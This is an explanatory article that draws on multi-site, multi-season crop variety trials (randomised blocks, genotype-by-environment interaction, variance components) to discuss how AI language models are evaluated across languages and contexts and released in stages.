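# Multi-site, multi-season crop trials as a model for staged AI release

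## What field trials measure, and how AI deployment compares

In a crop variety trial, plant breeders grow several varieties of a crop side by side and compare their yield, quality and resistance to disease. The variety that does best on one farm may do poorly on another, or on the same farm in a drier year. Breeders therefore repeat their trials at many sites and over several years, and under seed law in many countries a new variety can enter the market only in stages, based on such trials. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, because a language model, an AI system that answers text with text, may serve one language or group of users well and another badly. Since 2026, developers have often released their most capable models to a few users first and to more users later. Agriculture has about a century of experience in using a limited number of trials to decide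 whether something will work in places where nobody has tried it. The more closely the two situations match, the more of that experience AI developers can use.

### The breeder's question

A breeder has to decide which variety farmers should grow, where, and on what evidence. A *variety* is a type of a crop whose plants differ recognisably from those of other varieties, resemble one another, and keep their character when growers multiply the seed. The smallest unit of a trial is the *plot*, a strip of ground planted with a single variety. Neighbouring plots tend to be more alike than distant ones, as *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (2026) discusses. Breeders assign varieties to plots at random so that no variety systematically gets the better soil.

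A plot's yield depends on the variety planted and on many other factors. Werner (2022), in *Design and analysis of field trials*, a manual for breeding programmes, lists soil, rainfall, temperature, sunlight, weeds, pests, diseases and measurement errors, and notes that their combined effect is specific to one location in one season. An *environment* is one site in one year, so a field used for two years of a trial counts as two environments. A *multi-environment trial* is a set of trials of the same varieties at several sites, usually over several years.

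Trial sites matter mainly as a sample of the environments in which farmers will grow a programme's varieties. Werner defines the *target population of environments* as the whole set of these farms and future seasons. No trial can cover it, because part of it lies in the future. *Integrating Envirotyping and Phenomics for AI-Enabled Multi-Environment Genomic Prediction in Crop Breeding* (2026), a review of prediction methods, adds that the target population is a distribution rather than a list of sites. It therefore matters how often a given kind of drought occurs, and under what farm management, as well as whether it can occur.

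### When the better variety depends on the place

*Genotype-by-environment interaction* is the extent to which differences between varieties change from one environment to another. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* (Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk, 2013) gives the example of two types of plant that are identical except in the genes for tolerating drought. One outyields the other in a dry field, but the difference disappears in a well-watered one. On a plot with a line for each variety's yield across environments, parallel lines mean no interaction, while lines that spread apart or draw together mean that the size of the gap depends on the environment. Lines that cross show *crossover interaction*, in which the ranking of the varieties reverses. This form worries breeders most, because the best variety then depends on where it will grow. Werner considers crossover interaction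 common and an obstacle to selection, but does not consider interaction without crossover an obstacle.

For example, variety A might yield 8 tonnes per hectare at one site and 6 at another, while variety B yields 7 at both.

| Yield (t/ha) | Site 1 | Site 2 | Variety mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Variety B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Site mean | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Varieties A and B both average 7 tonnes across the two sites, so the right-hand column alone gives a breeder no reason to choose one over the other. But A yields a tonne more than B at site 1 and a tonne less at site 2, so planting A at site 1 and B at site 2 raises the average to 7.5 tonnes.

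In Werner's formula, the interaction for a variety at a site is the observed yield minus the predicted yield, which is the sum of the overall mean, the variety's effect and the site's effect. Each effect is the mean for that variety or site minus the overall mean. Here the sites have effects of +0.5 and −0.5, and both varieties have an effect of 0, so all of the difference between the varieties is interaction. The predicted yield for A at site 1 is 7 + 0 + 0.5 = 7.5, and the interaction is 8 − 7.5 = +0.5. For A at site 2 the interaction is −0.5, and for B the signs are reversed.

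The example also shows why the target population has to be defined first. If a share *p* of the farmland resembles site 1 and the rest resembles site 2, A yields 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 2*p* tonnes on average, which exceeds B's 7 tonnes once *p* is above one half. With 70% of the land like site 1, A averages 7.4 tonnes and is the better single choice. The better choice therefore depends on where the varieties will be grown. Werner concludes that a variety has no single objective genetic value, and Malosetti and colleagues make the same point about trial data, where dropping a few environments changes the estimated effects of the varieties.

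Real yields also contain error, which the example leaves out, so an apparent crossover of half a tonne may reflect chance low yields in two plots. Malosetti and colleagues point out that interaction is hard to separate from experimental error using a table of averages, and that an analyst needs the plot records to do it.

### The same table with two models

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 of 100 in Spanish, while model B answers 70 of 100 in each. Both models average 70, but an English-speaking user should choose A and a Spanish-speaking user should choose B. If the developer publishes only the average, users cannot tell which model is better in their language.

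*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) reports crossovers of this kind among language models used as judges to mark other AI systems' work. Six models marked the same outputs on 55 software tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, in eight languages. GPT-4o's marks averaged 35.63 points above those of GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, in English, but 11.25 points below them in Spanish. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 7 reversed somewhere among the eight languages by a statistically significant margin. The reversals show that the models' behaviour changes with language, but not which judge was right.

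Mahmood and colleagues isolate the effect with the same calculation as Werner, which they take from the general statistics of two-way tables. They subtract the interaction to get one ranking of judges for all languages, and they warn that this would erase real differences in ability if some models are better in some languages. Breeders, by contrast, often want to keep the interaction and use it to match varieties to places.

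It is less clear how common crossover is among AI models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. The model with the best overall average, Gemini 3.5 Flash, lost to another model in 36 languages, but by a statistically significant margin in only 8, and the overall order of the models stayed much the same across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed models on ideological scales and found far more change, with 4 or 5 of every 10 pairwise rankings in English reversing in French or Spanish. However, some of those models had nearly equal scores, and the paper cautions that their order may vary from run to run. As with the unlucky plots, this is a reason to count a reversal only when repeated measurement supports both orderings.

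### Counterparts, strong and weak

The example treats a model as a variety and a language as a site. A fuller comparison needs the term *deployment context*, meaning the conditions in which people use an AI system: the language, users, instructions, tools, surrounding software and period.

| Crop trials | AI deployment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A fixed version of a model | Well, as long as the version stays fixed; **weakly** where the developer can change it under the same name |
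| Plot | One scored answer or conversation | Well; two models can even take the same question |
| Site | The deployment context apart from its period | **Weakly**: it has no natural boundary |
| Season | Period of use | **Weakly**: seasons recur, while habits of use keep moving |
| Control variety (an established variety in every trial, as the standard of comparison) | The current model | Well, if the current model remains available unchanged |
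| Target population of environments | All the contexts in which people will use the new version | Well as an idea; hard to describe in advance |

AI testing has an advantage over field trials because two models can answer the same question under the same instructions. Breeders can never grow two varieties in the same plot in the same year, so they must rely on randomisation and repetition to make the comparison fair.

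The control is useful for the same reason in both fields. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) compared two generations of one model family on finance questions, using the same prompts and scoring. The newer model, Qwen3-14B, beat its predecessor, Qwen2.5-14B, in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi but scored 22.9 percentage points lower in English. A developer who had tested only the new model, or compared the two in only one language, would have missed the gains, the loss or both.

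The site is the part of a crop trial with the weakest counterpart in AI deployment. A field has fixed boundaries and a known location, and the breeder can return to it next year. Language is an imperfect substitute because results can differ within a single language. Romanou and colleagues measured how much more accurately models answered questions about a country in Spanish than in English translation. The advantage was larger than the Spanish average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller for Panama and Uruguay. Splitting languages by country would still leave out the effect of the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, either in response to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task shifted the models' preferences, and in the one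 model where the team made the comparison, it shifted them more than rewording the question did.

A model's performance can also depend heavily on the people and procedures around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials in which physicians diagnosed the same case descriptions. In the first, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by a non-significant 2 percentage points over a control group. In the second, the physician and the model assessed each case independently, then the model combined the two assessments. Accuracy reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The article concludes that evaluators should assess the whole deployed configuration. In the breeder's table, this corresponds to a single cell, one variety in one environment, which matters more than the variety's average across environments.

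Breeders face a milder form of the boundary problem, since they must decide which farms belong to one target population. Werner mentions production systems and farmers' preferences among the criteria, besides soil and climate. But breeders start from physical places, while an AI developer must first define the contexts. Defining them broadly will average crossovers away, while defining them narrowly will leave too few observations in each to tell a crossover from noise.

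### A variety that changes in the bag

A seed variety must keep its identity from one harvest to the next, but hosted AI models carry no such guarantee. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine companies that offer their own models online disclose changes after release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, had used the name *deepseek-chat* continuously since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the underlying model. Such a name is an alias, which points to whichever version the company currently recommends, while a snapshot identifies one fixed version. All nine companies offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on offer was the one in the published safety evaluation.

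Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from changes to the system around it, such as standing instructions, filters and tools, and from differences between the chat product and the programming interface. In a crop trial, changing the weights would be like planting a different variety, while changing the standing instructions would be like altering the field it grows in. A user who notices different answers cannot tell which has happened, and a trial result from last month may not describe the current model or the system around it.

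*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports one such change. In October 2025, the study had Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, score ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, the scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they had settled between 70 and 75. The mean through the programming interface stayed at 24.8. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online access points for models every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Although these are a minority and the changes are inferred from outside, they are enough reason not to assume that a model's name always refers to the same model. A comparison with crop trials therefore holds only for a fixed snapshot of a model, with the surrounding system also recorded.

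Crop trials run for several seasons, and more testing today cannot give an AI developer the equivalent. A breeder can treat three years of weather as a small sample of future years, though an imperfect one in a changing climate. An AI developer can test a model in a thousand contexts in a day, but cannot test it in next year's, when users will have found new purposes for it and different software will surround it.

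### Who has made the comparison

No published work appears to develop the parallel between variety trials and staged AI release in detail, so the table of counterparts rests only on the argument given for each row. Several authors have borrowed from the underlying biology. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares a model's fixed weights and changing prompts to the water flea *Daphnia*, which can grow defences or not depending on cues from its surroundings, with no change in its genes. That comparison covers how one genotype responds to its environment, but not how to choose among several.

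*Model Medicine* (Jeong, March 2026) comes closer. It proposes a medical science of AI models and borrows gene-environment interaction from behavioural genetics, treating the weights as DNA and the instructions, hardware and surroundings as layers of environment. Its evidence comes from Agora-12, a simulated economy in which AI agents trade, negotiate, form alliances and try to survive on limited resources. Jeong ran four models (EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) under 60 controlled conditions and recorded 24,923 decisions by 720 agents.

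An analysis of variance, the standard method for dividing variation among its causes, then compared survival rates by model and by language. Survival differed clearly by model (F = 9.20, p = 0.00005) but not clearly by language alone (p = 0.235). The interaction of model and language was significant (F = 2.99, p = 0.039). If language affected all four models alike, an interaction at least this strong would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. Breeders estimate the same kind of quantity, and the pattern resembles the two-by-two example, where a weak average effect can hide differences in opposite directions. The evidence is modest, however, and does not establish a crossover, because a model that led in every language by varying margins could produce the same F.

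Jeong acknowledges the limits of the Agora-12 data and ranks it as reference material at the level of a case report. Survival is a blunt measure, since a model may survive by following instructions closely or by recovering well from setbacks. The experiment also had no baseline for normal behaviour, whereas crop trials grow a control variety at every site to help establish one. The simulation put its agents under severe scarcity, much like the managed stress trials Malosetti and colleagues describe, in which researchers deliberately impose drought or poor soil to study how plants respond. Breeders who want to know how a variety will perform on ordinary farms use multi-environment trials instead, and Agora-12 has no equivalent.

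## Randomised plots at a single site

A breeder cannot tell by looking at a field how much of a plot's yield comes from the variety and how much from the soil. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, gave an example from Rothamsted, the English agricultural research station where he worked as a statistician. In 1910 two researchers there chose an acre of wheat that looked uniform, treated it all alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Even after smoothing to remove very local variation, the yield ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poorest parts to about 37 in the best. A breeder who had planted one variety on the poor ground and another on the good would have credited the second variety with a large lead that came from the soil. Fisher's remedy combined replication, randomisation and blocking.

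### Replication, randomisation and blocking

*Replication* means growing each variety on several plots, so that the effects of good and bad plots partly cancel. If results from single plots have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*, the mean of *r* independent plots has a standard deviation of *s*/√*r*, so using four plots instead of one halves the error. Replication also lets the breeder estimate the error, because plots of the same variety differ only through soil, damage and handling. With one plot per variety, the breeder cannot judge whether a difference between varieties is due to luck.

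Replication fails if all the plots of one variety lie on the better ground. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, pointed out this weakness in a barley experiment that Rothamsted laid out in strips in 1852. All four plots fertilised with rape cake, the residue of pressed rapeseed, did better than all four plots without nitrogen, but a steady rise in fertility across the field could have produced the same result.

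*Randomisation* removes the ambiguity by choosing the plots by chance. Suppose the researchers had drawn lots for which four of those eight plots received rape cake, and that rape cake had no effect. The four best plots would all have received it in only one of the 70 possible draws. Because every variety has the same chance of good ground, the spread among plots of one variety is a fair guide to the error in comparing different varieties. Rothamsted gave these reasons for its change of method in its report for 1925–26. The older methods were liable to errors of at least 10% in any year, and nobody knew how large the error was in a given experiment.

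*Blocking*, which Fisher called local control, reduces the effect of variation across the extra land that replication needs. A larger area is more varied, so some of his contemporaries argued that adding plots would eventually stop improving accuracy. Fisher answered that breeders should compare varieties only within small blocks of land. Each block contains one plot of every variety, so differences between blocks affect all the varieties equally and cancel out.

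William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published under the name Student, had already argued in 1911 for comparing neighbouring plots, because rabbits that damaged one plot would probably damage the next one too. Ziliak (2011), in *Field Experiments in Economics*, reports Gosset's estimate that, for the same accuracy, comparing adjacent plots needed less than two-thirds as much land as random comparison for mangolds, a root crop, and less than half as much for wheat.

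### Four varieties in three blocks

Suppose a field becomes more fertile from north to south. A breeder divides it into three blocks running east to west and plants varieties A, B, C and D in each, in a separately randomised order. The table shows the plan, with invented yields in tonnes per hectare.

| | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 | Block mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North block | C 6.1 | A 6.7 | D 5.6 | B 5.6 | 6.0 |
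| Middle block | B 6.8 | D 7.0 | A 7.5 | C 6.7 | 7.0 |
| South block | D 7.8 | A 8.6 | B 7.4 | C 8.2 | 8.0 |

The variety means are 7.6 tonnes for A, 7.0 for C, 6.8 for D and 6.6 for B. The poor soil in the north lowers all four equally, so it does not affect A's lead of 1 tonne over B.

To find out whether luck could explain that lead, the breeder predicts each plot's yield as in the earlier two-site example, with blocks in place of sites. Variety A in the north block should yield 7 + 0.6 − 1 = 6.6 tonnes and yielded 6.7, leaving a remainder of 0.1. Within a single field, breeders treat this remainder as error rather than interaction. The squares of the 12 remainders add up to 0.32. Only (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 of the remainders can vary freely once the means are known, so the error variance is 0.32/6, or about 0.053.

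The standard error of the difference between two variety means, which is the typical size of a difference caused by chance alone, is then √(2 × 0.053/3), or about 0.19 tonnes. With so few plots, a difference has to exceed about 2.4 standard errors, or 0.46 tonnes, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A beats every other variety by more than that, but the order of B, C and D remains uncertain. If the breeder ignored the blocks, variation caused by the field's slope would count as error. The standard error would rise to 0.83 tonnes and the threshold to 1.9 tonnes, so the 12 plots would not show that A was better than any other variety.

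### Fisher against Student

Student wanted replication and close comparison but never accepted randomisation. Senn (2004), in *Added values*, recounts that Student and Fisher disagreed in private for about ten years before arguing in public at the Royal Statistical Society in March 1936. Student preferred to sow two varieties in the fixed order ABBA, repeated across the field. If fertility rises steadily, so that the four plots gain 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, A gains 1 + 4 and B gains 2 + 3, so the slope cancels. A random order can turn out as AABB, which gives B the better ground. Student therefore thought randomisation made the estimate of error valid, but usually by making the error larger. The fixed order was also easier to sow.

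Fisher objected that nobody could know the error of a fixed layout. If ABBA does cancel the soil differences, the usual calculation overstates the error that remains. Student regarded this as erring on the safe side, while Fisher complained that experimenters would dismiss real differences as luck. If the soil varies in the same pattern as the layout, the calculation understates the error.

Later that year, Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, tried the method on an existing field of 1,500 short rows of wheat, all of one variety. They labelled strips of the field ABBA as if they contained two varieties, though the true difference was zero. "Variety A" nevertheless yielded 1.745% more. The standard error calculated from the layout was 0.659%, so the difference would have counted as significant. Choosing ABBA or BAAB at random for each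 group of four strips would have given a standard error of 0.699%.

This shows that a fixed layout can mislead, but one field cannot show how often. The same data also support part of Student's case, because randomising the order within pairs of strips gave a higher standard error, 0.912%, than keeping the balanced groups of four. Ziliak, who sides with Student, adds that the statistician Jerzy Neyman also valued the ABBA method, while conceding that its estimate of error was not quite correct. Senn leans towards Fisher but thinks the dispute matters less in practice than the two men thought. A breeder can get most of both advantages by balancing the differences known in advance and randomising the rest, as choosing at random between ABBA and BAAB does.

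### The rules for official trials in the UK

Current UK rules combine blocking and randomisation in this way. The Animal and Plant Health Agency's *VCU trials* (2024) covers the tests of value for cultivation and use (VCU) that a new variety of a major crop must pass before it can join the national lists. Trials of up to 14 varieties normally use randomised complete blocks, as in the four-variety plan. For 15 or more, the agency recommends *incomplete blocks*, each containing only some of the varieties.

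A complete block of 30 varieties would cover too much ground to be uniform, so each block holds only some of the varieties. Yates proposed the name "incomplete randomized blocks" in 1935 and gave the example of identical twins, who make a well-matched block but can receive only two treatments between them. In the recommended design, the alpha-lattice, several small blocks together make up one full set of the varieties. The designer arranges the varieties so that comparisons between pairs are as efficient as possible on average, and the analyst adjusts each variety's mean for the blocks it grew in.

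Where yield is a major part of the assessment, every variety needs at least two plots. The agency advises against trials with fewer than 12 plots, because each trial should give a reliable estimate of its own error. The four-variety plan just meets this standard. Every trial also includes at least one control variety for each category of the crop, such as early or late maturity. These controls connect the candidates to listed varieties from earlier years' trials.

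The rules also restrict randomisation where it would do harm. Tall plants can dominate short neighbours, so a designer who knows the heights in advance may keep the tallest and shortest apart. After harvest, the analyst compares each plot's yield with the prediction. If the difference is more than 2.8 times its typical size, the analyst must check the record with the grower, and a separate inspector decides whether there is a valid reason to exclude the plot.

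### A benchmark as one site

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Running it under one set of instructions resembles a trial at one site. Each question acts as a block, because a hard question lowers every model's score just as poor soil lowers every variety's yield. Mandujano Reyes (2026) treats questions this way in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, borrowing the term "block effect" for a question's difficulty.

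Chance affects a benchmark score through the choice of questions and through the model's answers, which can differ when the same question is repeated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose a model answers *n* such questions *k* times each. Its probability *p* of answering a question correctly varies across the population, with mean μ and variance *b*.

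A single answer scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *k* independent answers divides this by *k*. Let *w* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions, which is the variance within questions. Since the average of *p*² is μ² + *b*, *w* equals μ − μ² − *b*. The average score on a randomly chosen question therefore has a variance of *b* + *w*/*k*, and the mean of *n* independent questions has

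variance of the score = (*b* + *w*/*k*) / *n*.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove the same result. More questions reduce both parts of the variance, but more runs reduce only *w*/*k*. In an example of Miller's, difficulty is spread evenly, so that *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Then *b* is 1/12 and *w* is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error (percentage points) |
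|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 |

Asking 300 questions once gives as much information as asking 100 questions an unlimited number of times. On real benchmarks, repetition may help even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval, the range of plausible scores, by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The team used a setting that makes answers fairly consistent, and repetition would help more if answers varied more. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills with 1,000 tasks run three times each, differences between tasks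 similarly accounted for 85–92% of the variance.

Randomisation is still useful in testing AI models, even though two models can answer the same question. Zhou and colleagues ran their models on different days over two weeks, and the website that judged the models' programs failed 7.3% of the runs for being too slow. If the website was slow one day, the delay could have counted against only one model. Submitting all the models' programs in random order would spread such a delay among them.

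### Pairing models and grouping questions

Testing two models on the same questions is a form of blocking, and it makes the comparison more precise. If *V* is the variance of each model's question scores and *C* is their covariance (the extent to which they rise and fall together), the difference between their average scores on *n* questions has variance (2*V* − 2*C*)/*n*. With separate sets of questions, *C* would be zero. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so *C* is usually positive when they share a set, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference.

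Repetition is also more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, so variation between runs is a larger share of what remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest detectable difference between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half the problems, it is 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers it to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

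Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions, with and without blocking by question. Blocking raised the F statistic, which compares the differences between models with the error, from 2.90 to 4.45. The number of model pairs that differed significantly was five out of 15 with or without blocking. Only three of these remained significant after correcting for the greater chance, when making 15 comparisons, that at least one will look significant by luck.

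The formula for the variance assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If each group has *m* questions and any two scores within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as for independent questions. With a correlation of 1, ten questions about one passage give only as much information as one. Miller therefore adds a term for the covariance within groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, adding this term made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

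A comparison of models needs a term for each question as well as one for the group it belongs to. Mandujano Reyes first included a term only for each question's subject, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a term for the question itself reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, because the analysis then paired the models' answers to each question.

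### False replication

A researcher who harvests one plot in ten pieces and treats the results as ten plots commits *false replication*. The same mistake is easy to make with repeated runs of an AI model. Suppose a model answers one prompt 1,000 times and is right 900 times. The standard error for that prompt is about 1 percentage point. But if prompts vary in difficulty as in Miller's example, the model's success rate has a standard deviation of 29 points across prompts. With *n* = 1, the formula leaves all of *b* in place however large *k* becomes, and the 1,000 runs cannot be used to estimate *b* or the model's success rate in other contexts.

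*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI systems in software engineering, compares two models by running them repeatedly on the same 164 HumanEval problems and treating each complete run as one observation. This validly tests which model does better on those problems, but with enough runs even a tiny difference will become statistically significant, although another 164 problems might reverse it. Wang considers such an analysis appropriate when only the particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

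Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model on their 99 problems as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems. For conclusions about the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

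Paraphrases of the same question are not independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases when it estimates the error.

A thousand independent questions may still share one language, one set of instructions and one scoring method, which makes them like many plots in a single field. Senn quotes a warning that Student gave about single-field results at the 1936 meeting. Citing Yates, Student observed that well-designed fertiliser experiments quite often gave a significant result on one occasion and an equally significant result in the opposite direction in another year or field.

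## Why trials are repeated across sites and years

Student's contradictory fertiliser results could both have been correct if the fertiliser helped in one field or year and did harm in another. More plots in the same field would only have made each result look more certain. Researchers had to repeat the whole trial at other sites and in other years to find out how far a result held elsewhere.

### Barley in Minnesota

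In 1931 and 1932, plant breeders grew ten varieties of barley at six experiment stations in Minnesota. Each station had three randomised blocks of one-fortieth-acre plots and used different land each year, according to the notes that the R statistics project supplies with the data. Immer, Hayes and Powers analysed the yields using analysis of variance in *Statistical determination of barley varietal adaptation* (1934).

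The differences between varieties changed with the station, the year, and the combination of the two. All three interactions were significantly larger than the error between plots. But the differences between the varieties' overall averages were significantly larger than the varieties' interactions with stations or with years. Some varieties were therefore better on average, although their lead varied.

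There is less evidence about years than about stations. The data cover only 1931 and 1932, which is enough to show that varieties responded differently to the two seasons, but not to estimate how much their responses usually vary from year to year.

Whole harvests also varied a great deal. *Multi-environment trial of barley in Minnesota at 6 sites in 1927-1936*, a longer record from the same stations, reports a crop failure at Crookston in 1928 and drought failures at Morris in 1933 and 1934. The 1931 and 1932 yields at Morris looked so odd beside the other stations' that some statisticians suspected the two years had been mixed up. Wright (2013), in *Revisiting Immer's Barley Data*, used additional records to challenge earlier beliefs about the data's accuracy. R-bloggers (2014) attributes the odd yields to ordinary variation between years. In 1934, for example, Duluth had an abundant crop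 and St Paul a meagre one. Such swings raise or lower the yields of all the varieties at a station together, so they are not interactions.

### Choosing the right error

*The analysis of groups of experiments* (Yates and Cochran, 1938) explained why the usual analysis of a single trial can mislead when researchers apply it to a series: trials differ in precision, and varieties differ in how strongly they respond to a change of place or year. *Variability of Herbage Varieties* (Talbot, 1982), a thesis on official UK trials of grasses and clover, summarises two of Yates and Cochran's examples. In a series of sugar beet trials, unequal errors could lead to false conclusions. In a series of variety trials, one variety responded differently from the rest to changes in fertility.

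One unusual variety can distort comparisons among all the varieties in a trial. Suppose the yields of four varieties vary from place to place with an interaction variance of 1, while the fifth has an interaction variance of 11. An analyst who assumes that all five have the same variance will use the average, 3, and calculate the variance of the difference between any two varieties at one place as 3 + 3 = 6. The true figure is 2 for two of the steady varieties and 12 for a steady variety and the fifth. The analyst will therefore miss real differences among the steady varieties and too often mistake chance for a real difference when comparing one of them with the fifth.

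An analyst must also decide which error to use. The error between plots is the right standard for judging which variety was better in the trial's fields, but farmers want to know about other fields. Fisher argued in 1935 that, to find the best variety for a whole region, researchers should compare the differences between varieties with the interaction of varieties and places. *Biometrie in der Nutzpflanzenforschung* (Piepho 2025), a lecture on crop statistics, quotes this passage beside a similar one from Yates and Cochran, who added that the method is legitimate in the ideal case where the trial sites are a random selection from all possible places. They admitted that researchers can seldom choose sites at random, and warned that averages from a merely "representative" set deserve less confidence.

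Actual trials fall short of the ideal of randomly sampled sites. The UK grass trials used the same experimental farms every year. Yan (2021), in *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials*, reports that Canadian oat breeders chose their locations out of necessity or because they were accessible. An AI developer with records of real use could come closer to a random sample of contexts than most breeders can.

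### The variance of a variety's mean

With several years and several plots, the model from the earlier two-site example becomes

yield = overall mean + variety + site + year + site × year + variety × site + variety × year + variety × site × year + plot error.

Here "×" marks an interaction. If a variety always does well on one farm's sandy soil, that is a *variety-by-site* effect. If a wet summer favours disease-resistant varieties across the whole country, that is a *variety-by-year* effect. If a storm flattens the tall varieties on one farm in one year, that is a *variety-by-site-by-year* effect.

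A *variance component* is the part of the total variation that comes from one source. The components that matter here are V(GS), V(GY) and V(GSY), for the interactions of genotype (variety) with site, with year and with both, and V(e), for plot error. Suppose each variety grows on *r* plots at each of *s* sites in each of *y* years. The effects of site, year and site × year are the same for all varieties, so they cancel when a breeder compares two varieties.

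The other effects do not cancel, but averaging reduces them. A variety's effect at a given site is the same every year, so its mean contains only *s* separate variety-by-site effects, and averaging divides V(GS) by *s*. The mean also contains *y* variety-by-year effects, *sy* effects specific to one site in one year, and *syr* plot errors. If all these are independent, their variances add up:

error variance = V(GS)/*s* + V(GY)/*y* + V(GSY)/(*sy*) + V(e)/(*syr*).

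The difference between two varieties has twice this variance. The formula has the same structure as the one for benchmark scores, where repeated runs could not reduce the variation between questions. Extra plots at the same sites in the same years likewise reduce only the last term.

*Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments* (Piepho, 2026) traces the reasoning to Fisher's example of an experiment on ten farms over five years. Fisher estimated the variance of the overall mean from *mean squares*, which measure how much the results vary from each source, such as from farm to farm or from year to year. He added the mean squares for farms and for years, subtracted the one for their interaction, and divided by 50. The subtraction corrects for double counting, because the mean squares for farms and for years both include the variation peculiar to one farm in one year. Fisher called farms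 and seasons "indefinite" categories because researchers cannot reproduce their conditions at will and can only treat those in the trial as a sample.

### Five ways to use twelve plots

Suppose the components V(GS), V(GY), V(GSY) and V(e) are 4, 4, 12 and 20, in squared decitonnes per hectare (a decitonne is 100 kg). Suppose also that the breeder can afford 12 plots of each variety. The table shows the formula's results, rounded, for five ways of distributing the plots.

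| Sites | Years | Plots per site and year | Variety × site | Variety × year | Variety × site × year | Plot error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Plot error contributes the same amount every time, because there are always 12 plots. A breeder who used all 12 at one site in one year, and looked only at the variation between plots, would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 1.7), or about 1.8 decitonnes, for the difference between two varieties. The correct standard error for predicting that difference at other sites and in other years is √(2 × 21.7), or about 6.6 decitonnes.

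Moving from one site to six in the same year removes most of the error variance. Doubling the number of sites again helps much less, because the variety-by-year term is 4 however many sites are used, and the error variance in a single year can't fall below that. Six sites over two years therefore give a lower error variance than twelve sites in one year, with the same number of plots.

### Components from real trials

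The invented components are close to those of winter wheat. Utz and Laidig (1989), in *Genetic and environmental variability of yields*, estimated components for 16 crops from official West German trials, mostly between 1976 and 1986. Four of the crops show the range, again in squared decitonnes per hectare:

| Crop | Variety | Variety × site | Variety × year | Variety × site × year | Plot error |
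|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat | 9.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| Spring wheat | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| Field bean | 15.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Sugar beet | 16.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 42.2 |

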